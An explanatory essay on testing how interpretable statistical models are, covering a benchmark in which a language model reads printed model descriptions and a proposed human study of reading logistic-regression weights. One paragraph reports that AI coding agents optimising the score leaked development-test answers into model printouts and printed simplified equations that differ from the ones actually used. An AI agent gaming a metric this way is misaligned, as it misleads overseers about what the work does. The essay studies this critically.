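User studies are slow and expensive, so some researchers have replaced the human reader with a language model. *AGENTIC-IMODELS* (Singh, Tan and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model because its goal is to build statistical models that AI agents can interpret. In each of its 200 tests, the language model sees only a fitted model's printed description. The language model may have to predict an output, say how changing an input affects the output, or find the input that gives a stated output. The fitted model's score is the share of tests that the language model passes.

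AI coding agents then repeatedly rewrote the statistical models to improve both this score and the models' predictions. Of the 16 existing methods they started from, ordinary linear regression scored highest, at 69%, on the 157 tests that the agents had not seen. The method that predicted best, a neural network, scored 17%.

This ranking agrees with the common belief that linear models are interpretable, but it isn't evidence about human readers. Singh and colleagues say it is unclear how well the score reflects what people can interpret. A language model may do long sums that a person would abandon, or fail where a person would not. On unseen tests about predictions for linear data, the language model passed 29% of those with two to four features in use, but 90% of those with seven to nine. These rates pool many kinds of statistical model, and the tests may differ in other ways, but that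 pattern would be strange in people.

The score also depends on which language model reads the text. Most tests used GPT-4o, a 2024 model. When the researchers switched to the newer GPT-5.4, the two sets of scores were strongly correlated (0.83), but the score of one method based on many decision trees fell from 0.53 to 0.15. Some scores dropped because GPT-5.4 declined to answer when the text lacked the necessary information, whereas GPT-4o sometimes guessed correctly by chance.

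Optimising for the score caused further problems. The printed text of some rewritten models included answers to the development tests. Other models printed a simplified equation but used a more complicated one to make predictions, so a reader who followed the text exactly would only approximate the model's predictions.

Language models could still help before a user study begins. If a capable one can't answer the questions from the printed page, the page may be missing something people would also need.

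### Designing a study of weight reading

No single question covers everything people mean by understanding, so a study should ask several about the same model. The following questions would suit a logistic regression whose formula and weights participants can see.

| Question | What a right answer would show |
|---|---|
| With a calculator, what risk does the model give this person? | The participant can carry out the procedure |
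| Without calculating, rank three people by how far the same change would raise their risk | The participant can anticipate the effect of the curve |
| How far must this feature change to reverse the model's yes-or-no answer? | The participant can work backwards from an output |
| Two nearly identical features have weights with opposite signs. Does the second one really lower the risk? | The participant knows that the weights can't settle this |
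| This person's record contains an impossible value. Would you accept the model's prediction? | The participant can use the model without trusting it blindly |

The ranking question is also harder to guess, because three people can be ranked in six ways. Participants should answer it before they get the calculator, or they may calculate the answer instead of anticipating it.

A study should include a group that sees the same examples and feedback as the other participants, but not the weights. The difference between the two groups' scores would measure what the weights contributed. Assigning participants to the groups at random would avoid the practice effect in Hase and Bansal's design. The test inputs should be new to everyone.

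After the last prediction, participants should explain in their own words how the model works, and two people should mark the explanations independently. Baer and colleagues' two markers initially agreed on only 86.5% of the answers they had to sort, even though the researchers had invented the rule, so the marking needs careful instructions. Confidence ratings after each answer would distinguish participants who are wrong but confident from those who know they don't understand the model.

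The results should include the spread of individual scores, because the way to reduce errors depends on it. If everyone makes occasional mistakes, a calculator might be enough, but if most people are guessing, they need to learn what the weights mean.

Researchers should decide in advance which question matters most, based on who will read the weights. An attorney checking a risk score needs the exact output. A borrower deciding whether to pay off a debt before reapplying needs to know how much that would lower the predicted risk, which a lender could calculate for them.
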